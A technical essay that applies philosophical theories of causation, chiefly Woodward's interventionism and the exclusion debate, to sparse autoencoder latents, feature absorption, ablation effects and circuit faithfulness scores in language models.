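### Variables that cannot vary freely

The theory has problems when the value of one variable restricts the value of another. Woodward later proposed a condition, independent fixability, to identify such cases. It requires that interventions could set each variable in a causal model to any of its values, whatever values the others take. These interventions must be possible given logic, mathematics, definitions and metaphysics, but the equipment to carry them out need not exist.

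Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, calls variables "distinct" if they can vary freely in this sense and "constrained" if they can't. For example, the state of a road and a driver's mood are distinct, but a car's exact speed and whether it exceeds 30 miles per hour are constrained, because a car travelling at 50 is necessarily above 30.

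The features "short" and "starts with S" are constrained too:

| Is the word "short"? | Does it start with S? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | short |
| No | Yes | snake |
| No | No | table |
| Yes | No | None possible |

If we apply the definition of a direct cause to this pair anyway, it treats the two features differently. If the model always spells correctly, changing the word from "snake" to "table" changes the output from S to T while the answer to "is the word 'short'?" stays no, so starting with S looks like a cause. To test whether being "short" is a cause, we have to hold the first letter fixed. Changing "short" to "snake" keeps the initial S and leaves the output the same, and with any other initial letter the word cannot be "short". Being "short" therefore doesn't look like a cause. But if we leave the first-letter variable out of the causal model, changing "short" to "table"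 changes the output, and being "short" does look like a cause.

Even "starts with S" may not count as a cause, because any change to the first letter also changes the word. If the word's identity affects the output by a separate route, we can't manipulate the first letter independently of it, and the general feature appears to have no effect either. A well-known argument about the mind has the same form.

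### The exclusion dispute

A property supervenes on another if the first cannot change without a change in the second. A word's first letter supervenes on which word it is, and many philosophers hold that mental properties supervene on physical ones without being identical to them. Jaegwon Kim argued that this leaves mental properties with nothing to do, because every physical effect already has a sufficient physical cause. Baumgartner derives a similar conclusion from interventionism itself:

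1. A decision M supervenes on a brain state P, and P causes an action A.
2. The relation between M and P is not causal, so the route from P to A does not pass through M.
3. An intervention on M with respect to A must therefore be independent of P.
4. But M cannot change unless P changes, so no such intervention is possible.
5. By the 2003 definitions, M does not cause A.

Leaving P out of the model does not help, because an intervention must be independent of the other causes of A whether or not they are in the model.

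Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replied that such arguments control for the wrong things. In Baumgartner's reconstruction of the amended theory, if supervenience or a definition relates M and P, a test of whether M is a cause need not hold P fixed, and an intervention on M may also change P. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, adds that an intervention on a higher-level property changes its physical realizer at the same time, and that the realizer is not a confounder.

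Two examples support the reply. Total cholesterol is the sum of low-density and high-density cholesterol, so no one could change the total while holding both components fixed, but it would be odd to conclude that the total has no effect on the heart. Similarly, a pigeon that pecks at anything red will peck at a scarlet card. No one can stop the card being red while keeping it scarlet, but that hardly shows that red is irrelevant to the pecking.

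Baumgartner accepts both examples but doubts that they carry over to the mind. Total cholesterol is nothing over and above its components, and red is nothing over and above its shades, so neither pair could involve two separate causal routes. But a philosopher who thinks mental properties have their own causal powers believes in a second route, which an experimenter would ordinarily have to control for.

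Baumgartner also objects that the amended theory makes some causal claims untestable. A graph with an arrow from M to an effect of P and a graph without that arrow make different predictions only if M changes while P stays fixed, which is impossible. The amended theory nevertheless always selects the graph with the arrow. Baumgartner concludes that this preference is either an unsupported metaphysical assumption or a convention about how to draw graphs. As Baumgartner reports it, Woodward answers that both graphs represent the same causal structure because no possible manipulation distinguishes them.

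Accounts also differ on what an impossible intervention implies. Baumgartner argues in *The Logical Form of Interventionism* that, under Woodward's 2003 definitions, a causal claim is false if the intervention it requires is impossible. A 2008 paper by Woodward instead treats such a claim as ill-defined. On this later view, one cannot meaningfully ask whether M or P caused the effect in a model that contains both.

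Independent fixability excludes such models, but Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, argue that the problem returns even if every model satisfies the condition. Suppose that M causes an effect E in a suitable model. Replacing M with P gives another suitable model, in which P causes E. The same replacement shows that anything that intervenes on M also causes P and therefore has a route to E that avoids M, so it isn't a proper intervention on M. Anyone who accepts Woodward's exemption will reject the last step. Gebharter and Sekatskaya instead propose that a physical state might make a mental state probable without guaranteeing it. This proposal doesn't help with spelling, where the implication has no exceptions.

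The condition may also exclude too much. Functionalist theories define pain partly by the avoidance behaviour it causes. This means pain and avoidance behaviour cannot vary independently, so the condition rules out pain as a cause of avoidance, even though the definition requires it to be one. Some circuit labels create the same difficulty. If "say D_" means "whatever makes the model output a word starting with D", the claim that this feature causes such outputs is true by definition and no experiment could test it.

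Much of the dispute disappears for first letters. Starting with S consists only in being "short", "snake" or another such word, so by Baumgartner's own criterion, starting with S is related to being "short" as red is to scarlet. He and Woodward should then agree that neither property confounds the other, and that both describe a single causal process, one more specifically. It is less clear whether this holds for "harmful request" and the particular kinds of harm, since a request's harmfulness may not reduce to a list of topics.

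### Which description fits the effect

Even if both descriptions identify a cause, one may be more informative. Stephen Yablo proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning specific enough to produce it but no more specific. *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* illustrates the idea with a picture that weighs 32 pounds and falls off the wall. Under a strict version of the requirement, weighing more than 20 pounds caused the fall and weighing 32 pounds did not. By that standard, the word being "short" does not cause the answer S, because "snake" would have produced the same answer.

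Woodward uses proportionality more mildly, to compare explanations. Ideally, each value of the cause corresponds to a different value of the effect. "Red or not red" meets this standard for the pigeon, but "scarlet or not scarlet" doesn't, because the pigeon also pecks at other shades of red.

Franklin-Hall points out that this comparison depends on how one describes the alternative. A variable with the values "scarlet" and "cyan" also matches pecking and not pecking perfectly, so proportionality gives no reason to prefer red. The equivalent for spelling is a variable with the values "short" and "table", which match the answers S and T. A researcher who compares only those two prompts could make a word-specific explanation look perfectly proportional.

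Requiring the variable to cover all the ways the effect could come about is an obvious repair. It rules out "scarlet or cyan", but Franklin-Hall shows that it also favours causes too broad to explain much. The pigeon might also peck if someone gave it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum, so the best cause would be "red, or food, or tickling, or electrical stimulation". A circuit label chosen this way might read "the word starts with S, or the prompt asks for an S, or the examples all have the answer S". Woodward (2021), responding to such criticisms, treats proportionality as something that variables satisfy to different degrees, which makes it a guide to choosing variables rather than a test that only one can pass.

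A more useful check for circuits is whether all, or nearly all, of the ways of giving a higher-level variable a particular value have the same effect, as Woodward requires in *Downward Causation and Levels*. The molecules of a gas at a given temperature can be arranged in countless ways, but the arrangement makes almost no further difference to the pressure. "Starts with S" passes the check for spelling because "snake", "sister" and "short" all lead to the answer S. "Not 'short'" fails because it covers both "snake" and "table", which lead to different answers. Total cholesterol also fails as a cause of heart disease, because raising it through the low-density kind promotes the disease, while raising it through the high-density kind helps prevent it. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* therefore considers it unsuitable as a cause in a study of heart disease, even without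 confounding.

*A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* defends choosing variables partly for the measurements and modelling techniques that are available. Circuit researchers make a similar choice when they use latents as nodes because a trained dictionary already provides them. Convenience is a reasonable basis for this choice, but it doesn't ensure that the latents are proportional to anything the model does.

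### Latents can vary where meanings cannot

So far the argument has concerned properties of words, but the nodes of a circuit are latents, which are numbers that a researcher can overwrite. The word "short" always starts with S, but a researcher can switch off a "starts with S" latent, leave the "short" latent on, and run the rest of the model. Similarly, a program could read a database entry for "short" whose first-letter field was wrongly left blank.

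Such an ablation fits the definition of an intervention unusually well, because it overrides whatever would normally determine the latent's value and affects the output only through what the latent writes. Editing the prompt is less precise, because replacing "short" with "table" changes both the word and its first letter.

However, ablating a latent may leave a state that no input could produce. In the two-latent construction, the general latent writes f₁ and the subcase latent writes f₂ + δf₁. Inputs produce only the activations 0, f₁ and f₁ + f₂, and the token "short" produces f₁ + f₂. The table shows what remains after an ablation.

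| Absorption strength δ | After ablating the general latent | After ablating the subcase latent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | f₂, which no input produces | f₁, as for other S-words |
| 0.5 | 0.5f₁ + f₂, which no input produces | 0.5f₁, which no input produces |
| 1 | f₁ + f₂, unchanged | 0, as for words without an initial S |

Ablating a latent labelled "short" can leave the representation of a generic S-word, of a word without an initial S, or of something in between that never occurs naturally. The label alone is not enough to tell which. Real activations also contain many other features, so the ablated state is unlikely to match a natural one exactly. In practice, the question is how far it is from the natural ones.

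There is still a good case for treating latents as separate variables. Independent fixability requires only that interventions could produce each combination of values, not that the combinations occur naturally. If the moon can be a cause although no one can move it cleanly, an unnatural activation should not disqualify a latent, especially since a researcher can run the model and observe the result. Latents also satisfy stricter versions of interventionism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes setting a variable in an equation from changing a real system from one value to another. One can write an equation in which being a kitten instead of a lizard produces warm blood, but it is unclear what changing a lizard into a kitten would mean, whereas it is clear what it means to change a latent from 1 to 0 in the same model on the same prompt.

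The first objection is that the later layers' response to f₂ alone may reveal little about how they normally reach an answer, because training adjusted them to activations that inputs produce. Similarly, if a program crashes when a first-letter field is blank, the crash shows that the program reads the field, but little about what it does with a correct entry.

Latents are also less independent than ablation makes them seem. The encoder computes all of them from one activation vector, and a dictionary usually has many more latents than the vector has dimensions. Their values therefore cannot all vary freely, just as three readings of a two-number vector cannot. This means that the values the encoder reads fail independent fixability, even for latents with unrelated meanings. A researcher can, however, freely set the amount that each latent writes. For example, if the general latent reads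 plain f₁ and fires at full strength alongside the subcase latent, ablating the subcase latent removes δf₁ from the activation. If the researcher then ran the encoder again, the general latent would drop from 1 to 1 − δ, even though the researcher had not changed it directly.

Finally, the variables depend on the dictionary as much as on the model. Another dictionary trained on the same model may give a different δ and so change which latents count as causes.

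Despite these objections, ablating a latent is a legitimate way to test how later layers respond to what it writes. Interpreting the result through the latent's label requires more caution, because ablating the "starts with S" latent removes the model's representation of the initial S only if no other latent carries part of it.

### One contribution or two

The cholesterol example has a close counterpart in the two-latent dictionary. Let g be the activation of the general latent and s that of the subcase latent. Together they write an amount of f₁ equal to

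T = g + δs.

Suppose that a later target t reads only f₁, so that its input from the dictionary is exactly T. Which variables cause t then depends on the choice of model:

- With g and s as the variables, raising g by 1 while s stays fixed raises t by 1, and raising s by 1 while g stays fixed raises t by δ. Both latents are causes.
- With T and s as the variables, switching s from 1 to 0 while T stays fixed means raising g by δ to compensate. The target does not change, so T is a cause and s is not.

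Each model satisfies independent fixability, provided that the researcher may set g to negative values. A model that includes g, s and T together does not, because any two of them determine the third when δ is above zero. The difference between the models illustrates Woodward's general point that the choice of variables can change conclusions about what causes what in the same system.

Woodward counts something as a cause without qualification if it is a cause relative to at least one set of variables. This rule, together with his exemption for quantities related by definition, makes g, s and T all causes of t. It reasonably answers whether a general feature and its subcase can both be causes, but it does not show how much they contribute. On "short", g contributes 1 − δ, s contributes δ, and T contributes 1. These add up to 2, twice what the target receives.

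Under full absorption, T is also the only one of the three that is proportional to the answer. The correct answer is S for both "short" and "snake", and T equals 1 for both, but the general latent is off on "short" and the subcase latent is off on "snake".

In the strict sense, double counting means treating one contribution as two. An example is taking g and s as independent reasons for the answer when both supply parts of the same T.

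But a model could also have two real contributions at different levels of generality. It might use the initial S for every S-word and, in addition, have memorised the answer for "short". The target's input would then be

t = T + βs,

where β is the extra effect of the specific word. If β is 0.4, the target receives 1.4 on "short" and 1 on "snake". Listing both contributions is then correct, and merging them under the label "starts with S" would hide the memorised one. (If either contribution is enough for the right answer by itself, ablating the other may leave the answer unchanged, so it is better to measure the target's input.)

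To tell the two situations apart, a researcher can hold T fixed and vary s. Any change in the target is then due to β. Chanin and colleagues ran something close to this test. They removed the first-letter direction from the "short" latent, ablated what remained, and found no significant effect. For that token, an explanation that credited the word's identity separately from its first letter would have counted the same contribution twice.

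## What ablation shows when latents overlap

An ablation measures how much the rest of the model depended on what a latent wrote. When two latents overlap, this dependence can differ greatly from either latent's share of the evidence. For example, if each latent supplies half of a signal, both may look useless or both may look indispensable, depending on how later layers respond to losing half of it.

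### What an ablation removes

For a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream, ablating a latent on one prompt takes five steps:

1. Run the model up to the chosen layer and encode its activation x into latents.
2. Decode the latents and record the reconstruction error.
3. Set the chosen latent to zero, leave the other latents at their old values, and decode again.
4. Add the recorded error back and put the result into the model in place of x.
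5. Run the remaining layers and compare the outcome with the normal run.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) applies the same procedure to whole sets of latents. The error and the other latents contribute equally before and after, so the five steps amount to one subtraction:

x′ = x − aᵢdᵢ

Here aᵢ is the latent's activation and dᵢ is its decoder vector. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this form directly. Ablation removes everything the decoder vector contributes, including anything the latent's label leaves out.

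Because step 3 does not run the encoder again, a general latent in the same dictionary keeps its old value, even if the encoder would give it a different one on x′. Later layers do respond, unless the researcher freezes parts of them.

Zero is a reasonable baseline for a sparse autoencoder latent because the latent is normally at zero. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) considers zero ablation unprincipled for most network components but makes an exception for units that are normally at zero.

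Researchers also have to choose what to measure in step 5. Cho and colleagues record the logit of the token that the latent represents. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* records accuracy on a task. Ameisen and colleagues record either the change in the whole output distribution or the activation of a later latent. When latents overlap, these measures can lead to different conclusions about the same ablation.

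### One loss, three responses

In the earlier two-latent dictionary with δ = 0.5, the general latent and the subcase latent each send 0.5 of the general direction to a later unit t on "short", so t normally receives 1. Ablating either latent leaves t with an input of 0.5, and ablating both leaves it with none. The table shows how much of t's output disappears if t passes on its input unchanged, or if it outputs 1 above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The numbers are illustrative.

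| How t responds | Ablate general | Ablate subcase | Sum of the two | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Switches on above 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Switches on above 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With a proportional response, the separate effects add up correctly. With a threshold of 0.4, either latent is enough to keep t on, so a researcher who ablates them one at a time will miss both. This is undercounting. Only the threshold of 0.8 produces double counting, because t needs both halves and each ablation receives credit for the whole output. (In terms of logic gates, the three responses are an adder, an OR gate and an AND gate.)

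The same comparison works for any response. Write F(u) for t's output when it receives an amount u of the general direction. The sum of the separate effects minus the joint effect is then

F(0) + F(1) − F(δ) − F(1 − δ).

This is zero if F is a straight line, negative if F rises quickly and then levels off, and positive if F stays low and then rises steeply. So whether ablation overcounts or undercounts depends as much on how the later layers respond as on the overlap.

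Unequal shares can hide the problem. Suppose the subcase latent supplies δ = 0.3 of the signal, the general latent supplies the other 0.7, and t switches on above 0.5. Ablating the general latent leaves 0.3 and turns t off, while ablating the subcase latent leaves 0.7 and doesn't change whether t is on. The separate effects add up to the joint effect, but the whole effect is attributed to the general latent, which supplied only 70% of the signal.

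Under full absorption, only ablating the subcase latent has any effect, and this removes all of t's input. Nothing is counted twice, but a latent labelled "short" appears to be the only source of the letter S, because ablating it also removes the general feature.

Whether the effects of two ablations add up can depend on how they are measured. Suppose two latents each add 3 logits to the correct answer's lead over a single alternative. Ablating one reduces the lead by 3 logits, and ablating both reduces it by 6, so the effects add. But the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.998 to 0.953 after one ablation and to 0.5 after both. The two single effects sum to about 0.09, while the joint effect is about 0.50. Accuracy is even less informative, because the correct answer still ranks first after either single ablation.

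*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, in which the model reads a sentence about two people and has to name the one who receives an object. Ablating a latent that is selective for one name reduced the model's preference for that name by about 0.7 logits, but with fifteen such latents ablated together, the model still answered 98% of the prompts correctly. The correct name led by 3.73 logits on average, so a loss of 0.7 would rarely change which name the model preferred. The latents also favour different names, so ablating fifteen doesn't necessarily remove fifteen times as much on any one prompt.

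Removing the general direction itself avoids the problem of its division between latents. In the worked example, projecting f₁ out of the activation removes all of t's output for every δ and all three responses. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) recommends this method for a network whose units perform logical operations. Ablating a single unit that separated function words from content words changed next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount, because many other units carried the same distinction. Removing the direction removes that distinction from all of them at once. However, the researcher has to know the direction beforehand, and the result measures the importance of the feature, not how much each latent contributes.

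### Causes that hide one another

Mueller connects these results to a general weakness of counterfactual theories of causation, which say that an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would break it, a case philosophers call overdetermination. The bottle would still break if either rock were removed, so by this test neither rock caused the break.

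In Mueller's version for networks, two neurons both raise the activation of a later neuron that saturates. Either one alone brings the later neuron close to its maximum, so a search that ablates one neuron at a time will find almost no effect for either. The threshold of 0.4 in the table is an extreme case of this.

Unlike Suzy's and Billy's rocks, the two latents are parts of one representation that the dictionary has divided. For the same model and prompt, a dictionary with δ = 0 would show a single general latent whose ablation turns t off. A researcher who finds apparent overdetermination among overlapping latents should therefore check whether it persists with a different dictionary before concluding that the model contains a backup.

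Mueller also distinguishes preemption, where one cause prevents another from having its effect. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, Billy's has nothing to hit, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. A researcher can find such a backup by ablating the first cause and searching again. Mueller cites the known example of attention heads that take over when others are removed. Mueller acknowledged, however, that as of 2024 no one had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that causes in neural networks usually add to one another, so each has a measurable effect.

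Testing every combination of components would solve the problem but is impractical, since a hundred active latents already form 4,950 pairs. Mueller suggests searching greedily over sets and intervening in both directions, by ablating a component where it is active and injecting it where it is not. For overlapping latents, labels could be used to narrow the search to pairs in which one latent's meaning implies the other's.

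In the worked example, injecting a latent gives the opposite result from ablating it. Take an input with neither latent active and add one latent's contribution of 0.5. If t switches on above 0.4, this turns it on, although ablating the same latent from "short" had no effect. If t switches on above 0.8, injection has no effect, although ablation turned t off. In both cases, the two effects average 0.5 for each latent, and these averages add up to the joint effect. (For two contributors, this average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result.) Measuring these effects still involves putting the model into states that natural inputs may never produce.

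A second weakness is that dependence is not transitive, so it can hold at each step of a causal chain but not between the first event and the last. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but it would be odd to say that the boulder caused the hiker's survival, because the hiker would also have lived if there had been no boulder.

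Absorption produces this pattern. In the two-latent example, s₂ lowers the general latent and the general latent raises t, but s₂ has no effect on t. Ablating s₂ and the general latent separately would still confirm both edges in the chain.

Keeping only nodes whose ablation changes the model's final output would correctly drop s₂, but Mueller shows that it can also discard real steps. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in the small model Pythia-70M contained a "next item" latent with no incoming edges. Mueller traced the circuit again, measuring effects on that latent instead of on the output. The new graph contained a chain from latents for individual numbers, to sequences of numbers, to increasing sequences. Mueller advises reading each edge as a local claim and assuming nothing about nodes further apart unless everything between them passes through a bottleneck.

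### When a general latent seems to compensate

Removing a subcase's feature, f₂, can make its general latent rise, only because that latent's encoder no longer has any f₂ to subtract. The rise can be mistaken for a backup taking over. It can also be mistaken for a release from suppression, because *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes absorption as a specific latent suppressing a general one.

The observed effect depends on where the researcher intervenes. Suppose the next layer's dictionary has the same δ, and the activation reaches it unchanged. The table compares removing s₂ at an earlier layer with ablating the subcase latent itself.

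| Intervention | Amount of f₁ left | General latent at the next layer | At δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 − δ | 0.5 |
| Remove s₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate the subcase latent | 1 − δ | 1 − δ | 0.5 |

At δ = 0.5, removing s₂ doubles the general latent and sets the subcase latent, which had supplied half of the input to t, to zero. The model still represents the first letter as strongly as before. A researcher could easily mistake this for self-repair, because one input to t disappears, another doubles and the output stays the same. Ablating the subcase latent is misleading in the opposite way, because it removes half of the first-letter direction without changing the next layer's general latent. The loss of f₁ and the loss of f₂ cancel in that latent's encoder.

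Ablation can mislead in other ways when the encoder has different weights. The blog post *looking for feature absorption automatically* describes full absorption with a subcase latent that reads both the general and subcase features and has a bias of −1, so it fires only when both are present. Removing the general feature, "starts with S", upstream then stops the subcase latent, "short", from firing, even if the model still represents the word's identity. The general latent doesn't fire either, because it reads the general feature minus the subcase feature.

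Models also have compensation of their own, which may have a simpler explanation than repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then weakened the true-or-false signal in those neurons by degrees and measured how much other neurons and weight directions contributed. If backups switched on after a failure, their contributions should stay flat and then jump. Instead, most changed in a straight line:

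contribution = baseline + γλ

where λ is the strength of the signal, from 1 in the normal model to −1 when fully reversed. Of 81 directions tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and in 52 of those γ was negative. These 52 work against the main neurons even in the unmodified model, and an ablation merely releases their opposition.

The activation of an absorbed general latent also changes linearly as the subcase is weakened. If a fraction x of f₂ remains, the latent's activation is 1 − δx. Gradually weakening the subcase therefore can't distinguish a dictionary effect from the counterweights of Ahmad and colleagues, but a probe for the general feature can. Ahmad and colleagues measured the model's own components and did not use latents.

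The same experiments support testing components jointly. In models with two main neurons, disturbing both moved the other directions more than disturbing either alone. For small disturbances, the joint effect exceeded the sum of the two separate effects. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the excess to the signal that one neuron still carries when the researcher fixes only the other.

### When an ablation changes which latents are on

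In the examples so far, latents have risen and fallen smoothly. In a TopK dictionary, which keeps only the k highest encoder scores, a tiny change in those scores can swap one latent for another. Suppose k is 2 and the three highest scores are 5.00, 1.00 and 0.99. If an ablation lowers the second score to 0.98, the second latent's activation drops from 1.00 to zero and the third's jumps from zero to 0.99.

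Attribution graphs normally leave out such swaps because they keep the set of latents that were active before the intervention. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) zeroed one latent at a time in five public pairs of TopK autoencoders for small Pythia models and checked which latents were active in the next layer's dictionary. The set of active latents changed in 74% to 89% of cases. When it did, the latents that entered or left accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the total squared change in activations, depending on the pair.

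Li then compared two predictions of the new activations. The standard graph adds the predicted changes to the latents that were already on. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds them to the scores of all latents and then selects the top k again. The table gives each method's median error as a fraction of the true change, so predicting no change would give an error of 1.

| Dictionaries | Layers | Standard graph | Selecting again |
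|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, TopK | 3 to 4 | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-70M, TopK | 1 to 2 | 0.803 | 0.073 |
| Pythia-70M, TopK | 4 to 5 | 0.784 | 0.106 |
| Pythia-160M, TopK | 6 to 7 | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-70M (deduplicated data), TopK | 3 to 4 | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| Pythia-70M (deduplicated data), ReLU | 3 to 4 | 0.075 | 0.022 |

Comparison with the ReLU dictionary shows why TopK is the difficult case. Ablations in the ReLU dictionary also moved some latent across zero in 69% of cases, but a ReLU latent's activation grows continuously from zero, so these crossings accounted for only 5% of the change.

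Selecting again improves on the standard graph by less when a researcher ablates many latents together, because the prediction assumes that the layer in between responds linearly. In the Pythia-70M pair at layers 3 and 4, ablating all 16 active latents gave a larger error for selecting again (0.670) than for the standard graph (0.631). For a modest number of interventions, Li found it faster to rerun the model and read off the exact activations.

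The margin graph predicted latent activations more accurately than the standard graph, but it predicted the model's behaviour less accurately. Li put each graph's predicted activations back into Pythia-70M and tested whether they reproduced the ablation's effect on subject–verb agreement, measured as the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.285 logits for the margin graph and 0.146 for the standard graph. Predicting no change would have given an error of 0.237, so selecting again, as the margin graph does, was worse than ignoring the ablation.

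Li traces the problem to the reconstruction error. A swap removes one decoder direction and adds another, each at about the size of the cutoff, even if the model's own activation has barely moved. Across the TopK pairs, the decoded swaps were typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real change. In the model, the reconstruction error changes with the swap and cancels the excess. Li's patch kept the old error, so the excess reached the output. The result covers one task and one pair of dictionaries, but standard ablation also keeps the error fixed.

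Li's study concerns selection in general and does not isolate overlapping latents, but its analysis suggests what to expect from them. Swapping one latent for another changes the activation by roughly the cutoff times the distance between their decoder directions. For decoder vectors of length one, that distance is 1.41 between unrelated directions at right angles and about 0.77 between a general latent and one that has fully absorbed it. Swapping the overlapping pair could therefore change the labels in a graph completely while changing the activation only about half as much as an unrelated swap would. A graph drawn before the ablation also has no node for a general latent that absorption keeps off, so it can't show that latent switching on.

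### Latents that write to several layers

Cross-layer transcoders add a kind of double counting unrelated to what the latents mean, because one latent writes to several layers. Ameisen and colleagues warn that ablating a latent by subtracting its contribution at each layer while the model runs can count its effect more than once.

Suppose a latent contributes 1 to the output of layer 2 and 1 to the output of layer 3, and layer 3 computes its contribution from layer 2's. Subtracting 1 at layer 2 already reduces layer 3's contribution from 1 to 0. Subtracting another 1 at layer 3 takes it to −1. The intervention has removed the same effect twice, and the excess can grow over more layers.

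Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with what they call constrained patching. They compute the altered MLP outputs once, from the original run, and hold the outputs at those values over a chosen range of layers. Layer 3 in the example then loses exactly 1. However, the intervention also overwrites later effects inside the range. If removing a subcase raises a general latent's activation there, the increase is visible in the activation but can't fully affect the output. Iterative patching instead recomputes the latents at each layer and lets such changes continue, but errors build up with repeated encoding and decoding.

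Their rank correlation of 0.72 between graph influence and ablation effects comes from constrained patching. For each latent, they altered the MLP outputs from its own layer to two layers later and measured the change in later latents relative to their original activations. Because graph influence has no sign, they used the absolute size of the change. A general latent that rises when its subcase disappears therefore confirms influence just as a falling one would. The test supports using the graph as a guide to which latents affect one another, but a high correlation is only weak evidence about whether the general feature has changed.

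In many experiments, Ameisen and colleagues set latents to the negative of their normal activation, because setting them to zero often changed the output too little. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. Overlap between latents could be one reason. In their acronym example, reversing the activation of the single latent labelled "say _A" had only a minor effect, and they had to multiply it by −5 to see a clear one.

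Negative steering can double count the effects of overlapping latents. At δ = 0.5, reversing the general latent changes its contribution from 0.5 to −0.5, which cancels the subcase latent's 0.5. The unit t then receives zero input and loses its entire output, whichever of the three responses it has. Reversing the subcase latent has the same effect. This reveals causes that single ablations miss at a threshold of 0.4, but it attributes the full joint effect to each latent, so their effects always add up to twice the joint effect.

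### Measured effects of single and joint ablation

The most common subcase in studies of absorption is a latent for one specific token, such as "short". Cho and colleagues tested whether models depend on such latents, using dictionaries for several Gemma and Llama-based models. They ablated each latent wherever it was active and measured the change in its token's logit. In 178 of 208 layers, this lowered the logit significantly more than ablating other latents of similar strength did.

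The effects were statistically significant, but many were small. Ablating latents for ordinary nouns lowered the logit by 0.063 on average, and only 13% of these latents changed it by more than 0.1. For number latents, the average drop was 0.522. Effects also grew with depth. In Gemma-2-2B, ablations in the last quarter of the layers did 13 to 30 times as much damage as those in the first quarter, depending on the dictionary. Early ablations disrupted the following layers more.

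Cho and colleagues also measured how well the activation still identified the token after ablation. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate activation and ranks the tokens. They counted a token as recovered if its average rank was within the top five or no worse than twice its original rank.

| Dictionaries | Models | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaScope | Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-R1-8B | 96–98% |
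| GemmaScope | Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B | 62–71% |
| GemmaScope | Gemma-3-1B | 91% |
| BatchTopK | Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-1B | 68% |

The logit lens reads the same layer that the researcher has just changed, before any later layer runs. A high score therefore means that the rest of the activation, through other latents or the reconstruction error, was already enough to identify the token. The term "recovery" suggests that something happened after the ablation, but redundancy in the representation can produce this score without any repair.

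The comparison between families is weaker than the table suggests because the LlamaScope dictionaries belong to different models from the others. Comparisons within one model also gave conflicting results about which activation function makes latents more necessary. Cho and colleagues conclude that researchers should repeat causal tests when they change dictionaries. They measured only the effect on the token's own logit, so their results do not show how often a token's latent had absorbed a general feature. For example, an ablation might barely affect the logit for "short" while removing much of the model's information about the word's first letter.

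Joint ablations are less common than ablations of single latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* ablated selected sets of latents together. In all 12 combinations of task and dictionary type, this left accuracy lower than ablating equally large sets of similarly active latents. Joint ablation avoids missing latents that compensate for one another, but the combined effect doesn't show how much each latent contributes.

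The closest measurement comes from a model of gene activity in cells. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that a companion study ablated 20 pairs of latents from the same biological pathways, separately and together. The joint effect was typically 74% of the sum of the separate effects and never exceeded that sum. Adding up single ablations would therefore overstate the joint effect by about a third, which is the direction expected from double counting. In tests of eight groups of three latents, which measured every combination, the joint effect fell even further short of the sum.

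Both this study and *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* call their results redundancy, but the results are opposite. In the biology model, the joint effect of ablating latents is smaller than the sum of their single effects. In the logical network, removing a whole block of units did more damage than the sum of removing them singly. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "redundancy" alone whether single ablations overcount or undercount the joint effect. The biological latents also shared a pathway, which is a looser relation than one latent's meaning implying another's. No published study appears to have run the full set of single and joint ablations on a general latent and its subcase in a language model.

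## How overlap distorts faithfulness, completeness and size scores

Researchers score a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's behaviour remains. If two latents overlap and the circuit contains only one of them, the score can be perfect or near zero, depending on how later layers respond when they receive only part of the signal.

### Two scores from one ratio

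Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for circuits of sparse autoencoder latents behind subject–verb agreement. In one version of the task, the model reads "The athlete that the managers like" and has to prefer "does" to "do". A metric m records how strongly it prefers one verb form to the other. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

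where m(M) is the average for the full model, m(C) is the average with every node outside C ablated, and m(∅) is the average with all nodes ablated. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1, and one that does no better than the empty circuit scores 0.

To test completeness, Marks and colleagues apply the same ratio to M \ C, the model with only the circuit ablated. The ideal result is 0, because anything higher means the nodes outside the circuit can still do part of the task.

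Ablating a node here means setting it to its average over the dataset, with a separate average for each token position. The empty circuit therefore keeps whatever the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next, and loses only what differs between them.

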